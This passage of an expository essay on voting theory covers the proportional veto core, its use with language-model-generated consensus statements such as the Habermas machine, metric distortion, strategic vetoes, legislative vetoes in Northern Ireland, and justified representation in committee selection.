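The idea also extends to committees. If voters each approve a share $s$ of a long list, the best possible guarantee for a committee of $k$ is that any group larger than about $(1-s)^k$ of the electorate has at least one member who approves someone on the committee. For ten places and voters who each approve a fifth of the list, that threshold is about 11%. The group's members still need not approve anything in common. However, for every committee size above one, there is some $s$ at which no rule can both achieve the optimal guarantee and always satisfy justified representation, which protects large groups that do approve something in common.

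### The Habermas machine

A language model poses a different problem, because there is no complete list of the statements it could write. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas machine, which writes statements for small groups, typically of five people, to endorse. Members first write their opinions privately. One language model drafts group statements from these opinions, and another predicts how each member would rank the drafts.

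Chooi and colleagues describe a system that uses voting at two points. The system draws 16 drafts and keeps the one that wins under the predicted rankings. It repeats this until it has four statements, which the members rank themselves. Members then criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to produce revised statements.

Both votes use the Schulze rule, which compares every pair of statements by majority vote. If one statement beats each of the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule chooses the winner by comparing the strongest chains of majority victories.

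Chooi and colleagues object that this is the wrong rule for finding common ground. If three members of a group of five rank a statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last. Under the proportional veto core, those two could block it if the list had four statements. With 16 statements, a single member could block any of her bottom three.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule, under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Chooi and colleagues argue that this can harm minorities. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The Schulze rule treats the 99 much like a single statement, so the insulting one wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the core, a minority larger than 1% of the voters can block the insulting statement, because its members prefer the other 99. Having many similar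 statements helps the minority here, but copies can also hurt it.

### How much influence minorities had

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine neglected minorities. In about 77% of the discussion rounds in their main experiments, group members initially disagreed about the question. The researchers converted opinions and group statements into numerical representations, placed them on an axis from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how much weight the majority and minority opinions had in each group statement.

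The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. This rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after members' criticisms, somewhat more than the minority's proportional share. Among the participants themselves, however, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. In a separate comparison with human mediators, outside raters found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

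This is decent evidence that the machine doesn't routinely ignore dissent. But as Chooi and colleagues point out, the weights are averages, which can hide groups in which the minority had no influence. The measurement also uses a single axis of agreement, so a minority that objects to a statement for a reason unrelated to that axis would be hard to see. M has the same difficulty with a bridging score.

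### The core without a list

To give guarantees for every group, Chooi and colleagues replace the list of alternatives with a probability distribution over statements. A draw from it might be a language model's output for a fixed prompt, or what a randomly chosen person would say. The size of a set $S$ of statements is then $\mu(S)$, the probability that a random draw falls in $S$.

A coalition $T$ blocks a statement $a$ at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if there is a set $S$ of statements that every member prefers to $a$, and

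$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon.$$

The epsilon-relaxed core contains every statement that no coalition blocks in this way. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and equal probabilities on a finite list, it is the ordinary proportional veto core. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes blocking harder.

The critical epsilon of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition blocks it. It is calculated by adding each coalition's share of the voters to the share of statements that all its members prefer to the one in question, subtracting one, and taking the largest result, or zero if every result is negative. Lower is better, and zero means that the statement is in the core without any relaxation. In the ranked example with 100 people and 20 alternatives, M is 10% of the voters and prefers 95% of the alternatives to x, so the critical epsilon of x is 0.05. A statement that the other 90 people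 all rank last would have a critical epsilon of at least 0.85.

Some relaxation is necessary because an infinite set of statements may have no core. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and everyone prefers higher numbers. Everyone then prefers the next statement to whichever one is chosen, and since the next statement has a positive probability, the whole population can block the choice.

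For any positive $\varepsilon$, however, the relaxed core always has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The proof adapts voting by veto. Each of the $n$ voters in turn strikes out their least favourite remaining statements, up to a total probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/n$. Statements with a total probability of at least $\varepsilon$ remain, and no coalition can block any of them.

About 60 draws are therefore enough to include, with 95% probability, a statement that is acceptable at a tolerance of 0.05, but it is harder to identify which statement that is.

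### Finding a statement by sampling

The algorithm that Chooi and colleagues propose is simple:

1. Draw a large number of statements from the distribution.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
3. Remove that statement, and repeat until one is left.

The striking procedure is ordinary voting by veto, so the last remaining statement is in the core of the sample. The proof must then show that the sample represents the population and the distribution well enough. Each sampled statement outside the relaxed core has at least one coalition $T$ and one set $S$ that block it, and the sample only needs to contain nearly the right proportions of these, not of every one of the enormous number of possible coalitions. If neither proportion is too low by more than $\varepsilon/4$, the sampled members of $T$ can also block the statement within the sample, so it can't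 win.

The number of draws and questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithmic factor and doesn't depend on the size of the population. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many draws and questions.

Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Suppose there are only two statements, each the favourite of half the voters. If the model writes one of them with a probability slightly above $0.5+\varepsilon$, that statement's supporters can block the other. An algorithm must therefore determine which statement the model writes more often. This is like determining which side of a slightly biased coin comes up more often, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. The same argument applies to the number of questions when the voters, rather than the statements, are almost evenly split.

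For the guarantee to hold with a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof requires nearly 48,000 statements and as many questions. The first voter would have to name the worst of all 48,000. People find it easier to compare two statements at a time, and the algorithm can work that way, but each voter then needs one comparison fewer than the number of statements remaining. Across all the questions, that is more than a billion comparisons. No consultation could ask people that many, but a model that predicts their answers, as the Habermas machine does, might be able to make them. The formula covers the worst possible case, so a smaller sample could still do well on ordinary preferences.

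### Experiments with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested this with entirely synthetic preferences. They took 815 adults from an existing set of invented personas designed to reflect the demographic and ideological variety of the United States. For each trial, they selected 100 personas and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write one statement on behalf of each. The same model then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view.

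They chose six topics from a list of 13. By a rough measure based on simulated agreement scores, abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare were the most polarising, while policing, the environment and public trust in elections were the least.

Chooi and colleagues gave each voting rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then computed the critical epsilon of its choice against all 100 voters and 100 statements. They planned ten sets of 100 for each topic, with four samples from each set. They replaced random turns with simultaneous veto, which also picks from the core of the sample.

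They compared it with Schulze, plurality (most first choices wins) and the Borda count, which gives a statement one point for every statement ranked below it. They also had a GPT model write new statements, sometimes from the topic alone and sometimes with the 20 sampled statements and their rankings. These are the average critical epsilons:

| Topic | Simultaneous veto | Borda | Schulze | Plurality | Random statement | GPT, topic only | GPT, statements and rankings |
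|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 | 0.0103 | 0.0030 |
| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 | 0.0093 | 0.0053 |
| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 | 0.0080 | 0.0038 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 | 0.0085 | 0.0080 |
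| Trust in elections | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 | 0.0200 | 0.0095 |

Simultaneous veto did best on every topic, partly because critical epsilon measures what the veto is designed to achieve. The more informative result is that a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements was nearly always enough, far fewer than the worst-case formula requires.

Plurality did worse on all six topics than picking a statement at random. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first choices, fell between Schulze and plurality.

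Schulze's average critical epsilons are small. A value of 0.01 corresponds to one voter in 100, and on abortion Schulze's choice had a critical epsilon below 0.01 in 75% of the trials. The stronger objection to Schulze is that it occasionally produces a bad result. At the 99th percentile on abortion, the critical epsilon was 0.33 for plurality, 0.14 for both Schulze and Borda, and 0.02 for simultaneous veto, although Borda's average was lower than Schulze's. Chooi and colleagues suggest Borda as a practical compromise because it is easy to compute and explain.

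The rules also came out in the same order on real rankings, including data from the Habermas machine, Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest. Among the standard rules, Borda did best and plurality did worst.

### Statements that the model wrote itself

Chooi and colleagues conclude that GPT's idea of common ground agrees well with the core, and that its statements did better than many standard rules, including Schulze. Their averages only partly support the comparison with Schulze. All the versions they tried beat Schulze on abortion, but Schulze beat all of them on the Electoral College, healthcare, the environment and trust in elections. Because the new statements had no weight in the distribution, a single voter who ranked one last was enough to give it a critical epsilon of 0.01, which put them at a small disadvantage.

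More information didn't always help when GPT had to choose an existing statement instead of writing one. On abortion, its average was 0.0038 when it saw only the 20 statements and 0.0143 when it also saw how the voters ranked them.

The model did worse when all the voters were conservative. A statement on abortion written from the topic alone then had an average critical epsilon of 0.28, compared with 0.02 when all the voters were progressive. Giving the model descriptions of the 20 sampled conservative voters reduced the figure to 0.11, while simultaneous veto achieved 0.001. A platform that asks a model for a consensus statement could therefore get one that fits the model's assumptions about the general public but not the participants.

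The synthetic data limit all of these results, because a language model predicted, sometimes badly, how invented people would rank the statements. When the model had to score the statements, its scores mostly followed their order in the prompt. Chooi and colleagues therefore had it repeatedly pick its top ten and bottom ten, which gave more varied rankings. The prompt also told each persona to look for common ground, so even a randomly chosen statement was fairly mild. Real participants often write angrier comments, which might widen the gaps between voting rules.

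### Policies and shared models

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the same idea to choices that don't involve text. In its setting, a system must follow one policy on behalf of people with different goals. A policy specifies how the system acts in each situation, and there are infinitely many policies. The paper describes each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, so the set of all policies forms a geometric shape. A coalition's share of the people determines how much of that shape's volume the coalition can veto.

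In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Earlier fairness guarantees for groups of participants relied on strong assumptions about how much each party gains from a model. In *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (2024), Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues use only each party's ranking of the possible models and prove that a model satisfying a version of the core exists in very general settings. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) also lists applications to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

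## What a proportional veto costs

When M blocks x, the other 90 people lose the alternative they all rank first. The proportional veto core is designed to have this effect. Whether the loss is reasonable depends on how much worse off the 90 are with y and how much M would have suffered under x, and rankings don't measure either.

### When the majority loses its favourite

Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues introduced a way to put limits on this loss in 2015. It treats voters and alternatives as points in a space where distance stands for disagreement, so each voter ranks nearer alternatives higher. The cost of an alternative is its total distance from all the voters. A voting rule sees only the rankings, which many arrangements of points would fit. The metric distortion of an alternative $a$ is the worst ratio between its cost and the cost of the best alternative, over all the distances $d$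 that fit:

$$\mathrm{dist}(a) = \sup_{d} \frac{\sum_v d(v,a)}{\min_c \sum_v d(v,c)}.$$

In the example with 20 alternatives, suppose the 90 stand at x, the other 19 alternatives are all two units away, and M stands halfway between x and the others. The total distance is then 10 for x and 190 for y. If instead the 90 stand halfway and M stands at y, the totals are 110 for x and 90 for y. Both arrangements fit the rankings, since equal distances are allowed, and no arrangement gives a worse ratio for either alternative. A platform that picks x therefore risks a total 22% above the best possible, while one that picks y risks a total 19 times the best possible.

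No rule that uses only rankings and doesn't draw lots can guarantee a distortion below 3. With two alternatives and evenly split voters, the losing side may stand where its favourite is while the winning side stands halfway between the two alternatives. The winner's total distance from the voters is then three times the loser's. In *PluralityVeto* (2022), Kizilkaya and Kempe gave a simple rule that achieves 3. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points, and the last alternative to lose all its points wins.

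The proof takes a few lines. Each voter $v$ cancels the first-place vote of exactly one voter $v'$. The winner $w$ still has points at that moment, so $v$ likes $w$ at least as much as $t$, the first choice of $v'$. If $c$ is the best alternative, then

$$d(v,w) \le d(v,t) \le d(v,c) + d(v',c) + d(v',t) \le d(v,c) + 2\,d(v',c).$$

The last step holds because $v'$ is at least as close to $t$ as to $c$. Adding this up over all the voters shows that their total distance to $w$ is at most three times their total distance to $c$.

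Plurality Veto always elects an alternative that more than half the voters rank first, so M can't stop x. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, study a family of rules that runs from Plurality Veto to the proportional veto core. Each alternative starts with a point from every voter who ranks it among their top $k$, and each voter has $k$ strikes. Setting $k=1$ gives Plurality Veto, apart from the treatment of ties. When $k$ equals the number of alternatives $m$, the possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core. The worst-case distortion is

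$$2\min(k+1,m)-1.$$

In the example, x starts with 90 points for any $k$ below 20, and M has $10k$ strikes to use against it.

| k | Worst-case distortion with 20 alternatives | Result if M ranks x last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | x wins |
| 8 | 17 | x wins |
| 9 | 19 | x and y tie |
| 10 | 21 | y wins |
| 20 | 39 | y wins, or y and w are both possible |

What a group gets in return is what Kizilkaya and Kempe call mutual minority protection. Suppose a coalition $T$ ranks every alternative in a set $S$ below all the others. At protection level $\ell$, the coalition can keep all of $S$ from winning whenever

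$$\frac{|T|}{n} > \frac{|S|}{\ell}.$$

At level 2, only a majority can keep out an alternative that all its members rank last. At level $m$, a group needs just over its proportional share. The rule with parameter $k$ guarantees a level of at least $k$, so a platform can choose partial protection without accepting all the distortion that comes with full protection. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave open whether another rule could offer the same protection with less distortion.

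A defender of the veto can reply that distortion favors majorities. It adds up distances, so a small gain for each of 90 people can outweigh a large loss for each of ten. Kizilkaya and Kempe themselves describe rules with optimal distortion as prone to majority tyranny. The figure of 19 also depends on M being nearly indifferent while the 90 care intensely, which is hard to believe if 70 of those 90 approve y, as they did on the earlier approval ballots.

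Changing the measure doesn't settle the matter. If only the worst-off voter's distance counts, the distortion is at most 3 for every $k$, and x achieves this, as does every alternative that the voters don't unanimously rank below some other one. If the median voter's distance counts, Plurality Veto guarantees a distortion of at most 5, but the proportional veto core guarantees no bound once there are more than two alternatives. When the 90 are at x and M is with everything else, the median distance is zero for x and positive for y, so the ratio is infinite. Kizilkaya and Kempe conclude that protecting minorities may require a different objective within this framework.

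Part of the worst-case loss comes from how the winner is chosen within the core, not from minority rights. Suppose there are 20 voters and 20 alternatives, and each voter ranks a different alternative last. Nobody can block anything, so all 20 alternatives are in the core, and simultaneous veto ends in a 20-way tie. But 19 of the voters may share a first choice and be located right next to it, and the total distance from voters to any other winner could then be 39 times as large. A platform can avoid this loss by choosing the most popular alternative in the core, which overrides no group's right to block. That rule can't select x in the main example, because M's block keeps x out of the core.

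### Copies and the length of the list

Since a coalition's power is a share of the list, whoever writes the list can change what the coalition can block. Suppose someone adds copies of x that differ by a word or two. The 90 rank all the versions of x at the top, and M ranks them all at the bottom, with the original highest among them.

| Copies added | Alternatives | M can block | Possible winners |
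|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | y, perhaps w |
| 1 | 21 | 2 | y |
| 2 | 22 | 2 | x |

With one copy of x, M blocks both versions. With two copies, M ranks x third from last, so its two vetoes cover only the copies. The 90 can now block 19 of the 22 alternatives, including y. As a result, x was certain to lose and is now certain to win, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

M can keep out x and all its copies only while they make up less than a tenth of the list. M's allies could respond by adding nine more statements that everyone ranks below y and M prefers to x. That brings the list to 31 statements, of which M can block three. The other side could then add another copy, and so on.

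The intermediate rules are even more vulnerable to copying. With $k=10$, a single copy is enough to overcome M's veto, because x and its copy start with 180 points together and M has only 100 strikes. Copies gain nothing under Plurality Veto, since they only divide the same 90 first-place votes, but M can't block x under that rule even without copies.

Chooi and colleagues avoid this by measuring veto power against a fixed probability distribution over statements instead of a list. If a model writes neutral statements 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, posting the insult 20 more times doesn't change its 1% weight, so a small minority can still block it.

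This deals with participants who pad the list, but the example depends on the model writing insults only 1% of the time. If it wrote them 15% of the time, a minority of 10% could no longer block them all. When the voters are evenly split between two statements, adjusting the model to write one of them 49% of the time instead of 51% changes the winner, unless the tolerance is large enough to let both into the core.

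Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model, meaning a language model before the training that shapes its answers, because such models seem more politically moderate. They also suggest a model tuned for the purpose, or statements written from the viewpoint of randomly drawn voters.

Taking the statements from the voters themselves can undo the protection that the veto gives M. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) shows that the veto core still works when alternatives have unequal weights, and that weighting them by first-place votes gives the core behind Plurality Veto. If each randomly drawn voter contributes their own favourite statement, the distribution of statements has exactly those weights. Statement x then has a weight of 90%,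 and M can't veto it. M keeps its veto only if enough people write something other than their favourites.

Mueller's original procedure has a similar weakness. With 100 voters there are 100 proposals plus the status quo, and the 90 could submit 90 versions of x. M could use its ten strikes to remove the versions it finds most offensive, but not all 90.

So the dispute does move to whoever chooses the distribution, but that is still some progress. A platform can publish the prompt and the model before anyone knows which statements they will produce, and critics can draw samples to check how often each kind of statement appears. Neither is possible when the list grows as people post.

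### Strategic and wasted vetoes

Nobody outside a coalition can take away its right to block, because whether the ten members of M block x depends only on their own ballots, the number of voters and the number of alternatives. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that a lone manipulator therefore has two options: she can help block an alternative she wouldn't honestly block, or refuse to help block one she would.

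The core often contains several alternatives, so deciding whether a voter gains by misreporting her preferences requires a way to compare sets. A pessimist judges a set by its worst member and an optimist by its best. A theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz implies that some manipulation is unavoidable, because any rule that can elect each alternative on its own and that neither kind of voter can manipulate must be a dictatorship.

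Ianovski and Kondratev show that a pessimist who knows everyone else's ballot can work out, in time polynomial in the numbers of voters and alternatives, whether lying helps. Let $c$ be her least preferred alternative in the core. She puts everything she prefers to $c$ at the top of her ballot. In the next place she puts any remaining alternative that some coalition would block if she ranked it there, and she repeats this until the ballot is full. If she gets stuck, no false ballot would help her. In 2020 they left open whether an optimist can manipulate the core at all.

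A version of the running example shows how such a lie works. Five members of M rank x last. The other five rank it second from last, each above a different alternative that the 90 already block. Only five people rank x last, one too few to block it, so x is in the core. If one of the other five moves x to the bottom of her ballot, the six of them block it. Her honest ballot wasted her veto on an alternative that was already blocked, so she loses nothing by moving that alternative up.

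This lie is fairly harmless, since she really does prefer every other possible winner to x. Misreporting is more troubling when voters use a veto against a good compromise. In the earlier example of voting by veto, voter 1 ranks p, q, r and voter 2 ranks q, p, r. If voter 1 goes first and strikes r honestly, voter 2 strikes p and q wins. Voter 1 does better by striking q, because voter 2 then strikes r and p wins.

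Voter 1 has left r for someone else to remove. Sequential voting favors voters who can wait, and Kizilkaya and Kempe note that moving to the end of the order never hurts a voter.

Simultaneous veto removes the order of turns, but voters are still tempted to misreport their preferences. Suppose two voters both like r least. If both are honest, p and q tie. If only voter 1, who prefers p, moves q to the bottom of her ballot, p wins. If voter 2 also moves p to the bottom, they remove p and q at the same moment and r wins.

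A small minority is less able to gain by misreporting its ranking. Suppose M prefers w to y but pretends to rank y last. M then uses its single block on y, so x returns to the core. Under simultaneous veto, the best M can hope for is a tie between x and w, whereas honest voting would usually have given it y.

Ianovski and Kondratev summarise somewhat reassuring earlier results by Moulin and by Bezalel Peleg, in which strategic voters reach the same alternative as honest ones under several definitions of equilibrium. In the example with turns, the strategic outcome, p, is what honest voters would elect if voter 2 went first. These results assume that voters know one another's preferences well and are equally sophisticated. Those assumptions don't hold when an organised group faces a thousand casual participants on a platform, and the group can at least avoid wasting its own vetoes.

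### When a veto preserves the status quo

The best-known objection to minority vetoes comes from legislatures, where a minority can use a veto to stop all business. The proportional veto core can't produce this deadlock because at least one alternative always survives, and blocking one leads to a different decision. In a legislature, blocking a bill usually leaves the existing law in place, so a legislator who prefers that law to any change has a reason to veto every bill.

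When the only options are a bill and the status quo, a coalition needs more than half the voters to block either one, so the proportional veto becomes ordinary majority rule. On a list of 20 options that includes the status quo, a coalition needs more than 95% of the voters to be sure of keeping it.

The opposite danger, which gets less attention, is that a small group can veto the status quo. Six people out of 100 who all rank it last can remove it from a list of 20 options, even if the other 94 prefer it. In Mueller's procedure, any single voter can remove it. A rule that must then choose among the remaining proposals can force a change that hardly anyone asked for. Leaving the status quo off the list from the start has the same effect, without anyone voting to remove it.

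Northern Ireland's petition of concern is a practical example of a legislative veto. The Northern Ireland Act 1998 let any 30 of the Assembly's then 108 members demand that a vote pass with cross-community support. The motion then needed either a majority overall and among both unionists and nationalists, or 60% overall with at least 40% of each group. On 2 November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 in favour of same-sex marriage, but the motion failed because the Democratic Unionist Party, which had enough members to submit a petition alone, had done so. The UK Parliament legislated for same-sex marriage in 2019, while the Assembly was suspended.

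The petition works much like a bridging score, since it requires enough support on both sides of the dominant divide. Assembly members who designate themselves as neither unionist nor nationalist count towards the overall total but not towards either community's. Same-sex couples belong to both communities, so they had no veto as a group, and a rule meant to protect minorities blocked a measure that would have benefited them. Under a proportional veto, a 28% minority couldn't have stopped the motion in a straight choice between change and no change.

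The political scientist Arend Lijphart defended vetoes of this kind in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He argued that a deeply divided society can remain democratic if the leaders of its main groups govern together, and that each group needs a mutual veto because a majority could otherwise outvote it on matters vital to its survival. He acknowledged the risk of deadlock but expected groups to use their vetoes sparingly, because a group that overused its veto would invite others to do the same, everyone could see the harm a deadlock would do, and having the veto would make a group feel safe enough not to use it.

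Events in Northern Ireland are some evidence against the last of these expectations. In May 2015, a few months before the vote on marriage, two nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the Social Democratic and Labour Party, used a petition to stop a welfare bill. The UK Parliament tightened the procedure in 2022. The signatures must now come from at least two parties, and a 14-day period for reconsideration follows. This makes it harder for one party to block a measure alone, which is evidence that legislators didn't think restraint was enough. The change doesn't refute Lijphart's main claim, because without the veto there might have been no agreement in 1998.

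Donald Horowitz objects to guaranteed vetoes because leaders who have one can keep appealing only to their own side. In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), he wanted to reward politicians for being moderate. If candidates need votes from outside their own group to win, they have a reason to compromise before anyone has to block anything. One method is the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates and second preferences can decide the result. Another is to require candidates to win support in many places. Nigeria's 1979 rules required a winning presidential candidate to get at least a quarter of the vote in at least two-thirds of the states, which is close to a bridging score with states as the groups.

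How well this works for M depends on whether anyone needs M's votes. If two candidates each have 45 supporters, M's ten votes decide the election, and both candidates have good reason to drop whatever M finds intolerable. If 90 people already agree on x, its author gains nothing by appealing to M. Horowitz's approach also requires candidates who can change their positions to win votes, whereas a comment on a platform stays the same unless its author or a model revises it.

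## Justified representation

Blocking x does not put z on the page. When a platform has several places to fill, M can also claim that one of them should go to something M wants.

Party-list elections settle such claims by allocating seats in proportion to votes, so a party with 30% of the vote gets three of ten seats. Voters sort themselves into groups by choosing a party, but participants who vote on a platform's comments have no parties to choose. Suppose one participant approves comments 1 and 2, another approves 2 and 3, and a third approves 1 and 3. Each pair of participants shares one approved comment, and nothing in the ballots favors grouping one pair over another. A clustering algorithm would impose a grouping, but bridging loses M at that step. Justified representation (JR) doesn't require a choice between groupings, because it gives a guarantee to every large enough group whose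 members all approve some comment, even when the groups overlap.

### What JR requires

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed the condition for $n$ voters and a committee $W$ of $k$ alternatives. Let $A_i$ be the set of alternatives that voter $i$ approves. $W$ satisfies JR if, for every group $X$ of voters,

$$|X| \ge \frac{n}{k} \ \text{ and } \ \bigcap_{i \in X} A_i \ne \emptyset \quad \Longrightarrow \quad W \cap \bigcup_{i \in X} A_i \ne \emptyset.$$

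The first condition is that a group has at least $n/k$ members. This is the quota because the electorate divides into at most $k$ separate groups of that size and there are $k$ places to fill. The second condition is that all the group's members approve at least one alternative in common. If a group meets both conditions, the committee must contain an alternative that at least one member approves, though not necessarily one that they all approve.

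Suppose the list for the ten-place page consists of z and ten statements like x. Bridging then fills the page with statements that M rejects. The quota is 100/10 = 10, which M's ten members exactly meet, and they all approve z. The page therefore violates JR, and putting z in any of the ten places fixes this.

If y were also on the list, it would satisfy M's claim just as well, since everyone in M approves it. M has a claim to a statement it approves, which may be a compromise that 80 people like rather than M's own statement.

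With eight places, the quota rises to 12.5 and M has no claim. The same is true with nine places, or if one member of M leaves. Whoever decides how many comments fit on the page therefore also decides the minimum size of a minority that has a guarantee. If the page shows three comments, the minimum is a third of the participants.

One can check whether a committee satisfies JR without listing every group. For each alternative left out, one counts the people who approve it but approve nothing on the committee. The committee satisfies JR unless one of these counts reaches n/k, in which case those people form a group with a valid complaint.

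### Larger groups

Justified representation (JR) guarantees a large group no more than it guarantees a group of one quota. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and three places, in which 98 people approve both a and b, one person approves c and one approves d. The committee of a, c and d satisfies JR, although the 98 could easily have had both a and b.

The natural repair is to let claims grow with size. Call a group $\ell$-cohesive if it has at least $\ell$ quotas of members, $\ell n/k$ people, who all approve at least $\ell$ alternatives in common. The two best-known stronger versions of JR differ in what such a group gets:

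- **Proportional JR:** the committee contains at least $\ell$ alternatives that somebody in the group approves, so $|W \cap \bigcup_{i \in X} A_i| \ge \ell$.
- **Extended JR:** at least one member of the group approves $\ell$ alternatives on the committee, so $|W \cap A_i| \ge \ell$ for some $i$ in $X$.

Suppose there are again ten places, and 20 of the 100 people all approve statements p and q. Ten of them also approve r, the other ten also approve s, and none of them approves anything else on the page. The 20 people make up two quotas and have two statements in common, so they are 2-cohesive.

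| Chosen from p, q, r and s | JR | Proportional JR | Extended JR |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | no | no | no |
| p | yes | no | no |
| r and s | yes | yes | no |
| p and r | yes | yes | yes |

The first row fails because the ten people who don't approve r make up a full quota and all approve p, but approve none of the chosen statements. In the third row, the group gets two statements, but each member approves only one of them. Choosing p and r gives ten people two statements they approve and the other ten people one.

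Both versions apply only to groups with $\ell$ approvals in common, which may be rare in real ballots. Brill and Peters's *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* cites experiments in which large cohesive groups were uncommon and even a randomly chosen committee had a fair chance of satisfying extended JR. Satisfying extended JR is therefore weak evidence that a page is representative. Checking whether a given committee satisfies proportional or extended JR is also coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

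Brill and Peters therefore proposed EJR+, which only requires a group to have one alternative that all its members approve. If at least $\ell n/k$ people all approve an alternative $c$ that is not on the committee, at least one of them must approve $\ell$ alternatives on the committee. If nobody in the example had approved q, the 20 people would share only p, and a page with r and s would satisfy extended JR. It would violate EJR+, because two quotas of people approve p, p is missing, and none of these people approves two statements on the page.

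EJR+ is stronger than extended JR and easier to check. The check counts, for each alternative left off the committee and each $\ell$, the voters who approve that alternative but fewer than $\ell$ of those on the committee, and compares the count with $\ell$ quotas.

None of this gives M anything more. M is the size of a single quota, so only $\ell = 1$ applies to it, and all four conditions are the same at $\ell = 1$.

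### From approval voting to proportional approval voting

Approval voting, which takes the $k$ alternatives with the most approvals, violates JR whenever there are three or more places. On the ten-place page, for example, each statement like x has 90 approvals and z has ten, so approval voting picks every statement like x before z.

The greedy Chamberlin–Courant rule picks the most approved alternative, sets aside everyone who approves it, and counts again among the people who remain. On the ten-place page, it picks one of the statements like x, sets aside the 90 who approve it, and then picks z.

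Aziz and colleagues prove that this rule always satisfies JR. Suppose that a full quota of at least n/k people all approve $c$, but none of them approves any of the chosen alternatives. Then $c$ had at least n/k approvals among the remaining voters in every round. The rule chose a different alternative each time, which must have had at least as many approvals, so each of the $k$ rounds set aside at least n/k people. All $n$ voters would then have been set aside, which contradicts the assumption that this group remained.

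Once z is on the page, however, everyone has at least one item they approve of, so the rule has no basis for filling the other eight places. It also produces the bad committee in the example with 98 voters.

Proportional approval voting, which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, lies between these two rules. A voter who approves $j$ members of the committee contributes

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{j}$$

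to its score, and the committee with the highest total wins. Approval voting would count each of those terms as 1, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule would count every term after the first as zero.

If the page starts with ten statements like x, replacing one of them with z takes a tenth of a point from each of the 90 people, or 9 points in total, and gives one point to each of M's ten members, for a net gain of 1 point. A second statement for M would add only 5 points and remove another 10, so the rule gives nine places to the 90 and one to M. If M had nine members and the others numbered 91, the first swap would add 9 points and remove 9.1, so M would get no places.

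The same comparison proves that the rule satisfies EJR+. Suppose the winning committee leaves out an alternative $c$ that $\ell$ quotas of voters approve, and each of these voters approves at most $\ell - 1$ of its members. Adding $c$ would raise each of their contributions by at least $1/\ell$, and the total score by at least $n/k$. One of the $k+1$ members must then be removed. If a voter approves $j$ of them, removing any one of those $j$ lowers her contribution by $1/j$. Her losses over all $k+1$ possible removals therefore add up to at most one point, and all voters' losses to at most $n$. So at least one removal lowers the score by no more than $n/(k+1)$, which is less than $n/k$. Adding $c$ and making that removal would raise the score, so the committee can't have won.

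Aziz and colleagues show that only the weights in Thiele's sequence guarantee extended JR. If any later term is larger, a big bloc can crowd out a group with a full quota, and if any is smaller, big groups can get less than extended JR requires.

The drawback is that finding the best committee is NP-hard. Thiele also suggested picking members one at a time with the same weights. This method is fast, and Sweden briefly used it in the early 1900s, but it can violate even JR when there are six or more places. Aziz and colleagues left open whether any fast algorithm guarantees extended JR, and *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) provided one.

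### Rules in which voters pay

Two other rules reach proportionality by giving voters money. Under Phragmén's rule, named after a Swedish contemporary of Thiele, all voters earn at the same steady rate, and every place has the same price. As soon as the people who approve an alternative can jointly afford it, they buy it and their balances drop to zero. On the ten-place page, the 90 can buy a statement each time each of them has earned a ninetieth of the price. The members of M can buy z once each has earned a tenth of the price. At that point the 90 have just bought their ninth statement, so z takes the tenth place.

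Phragmén's rule satisfies proportional JR. By the time the last place is sold, the voters have together earned at least enough to buy $k$ alternatives, so an $\ell$-cohesive group has earned at least enough to buy $\ell$. If fewer than $\ell$ alternatives on the committee were approved by anyone in the group, the group would have spent at most the price of $\ell - 1$ and could have bought another alternative that all its members approve. The rule can still fail extended JR, because different members may have paid for different alternatives, so that nobody in the group approves $\ell$ of those on the committee.

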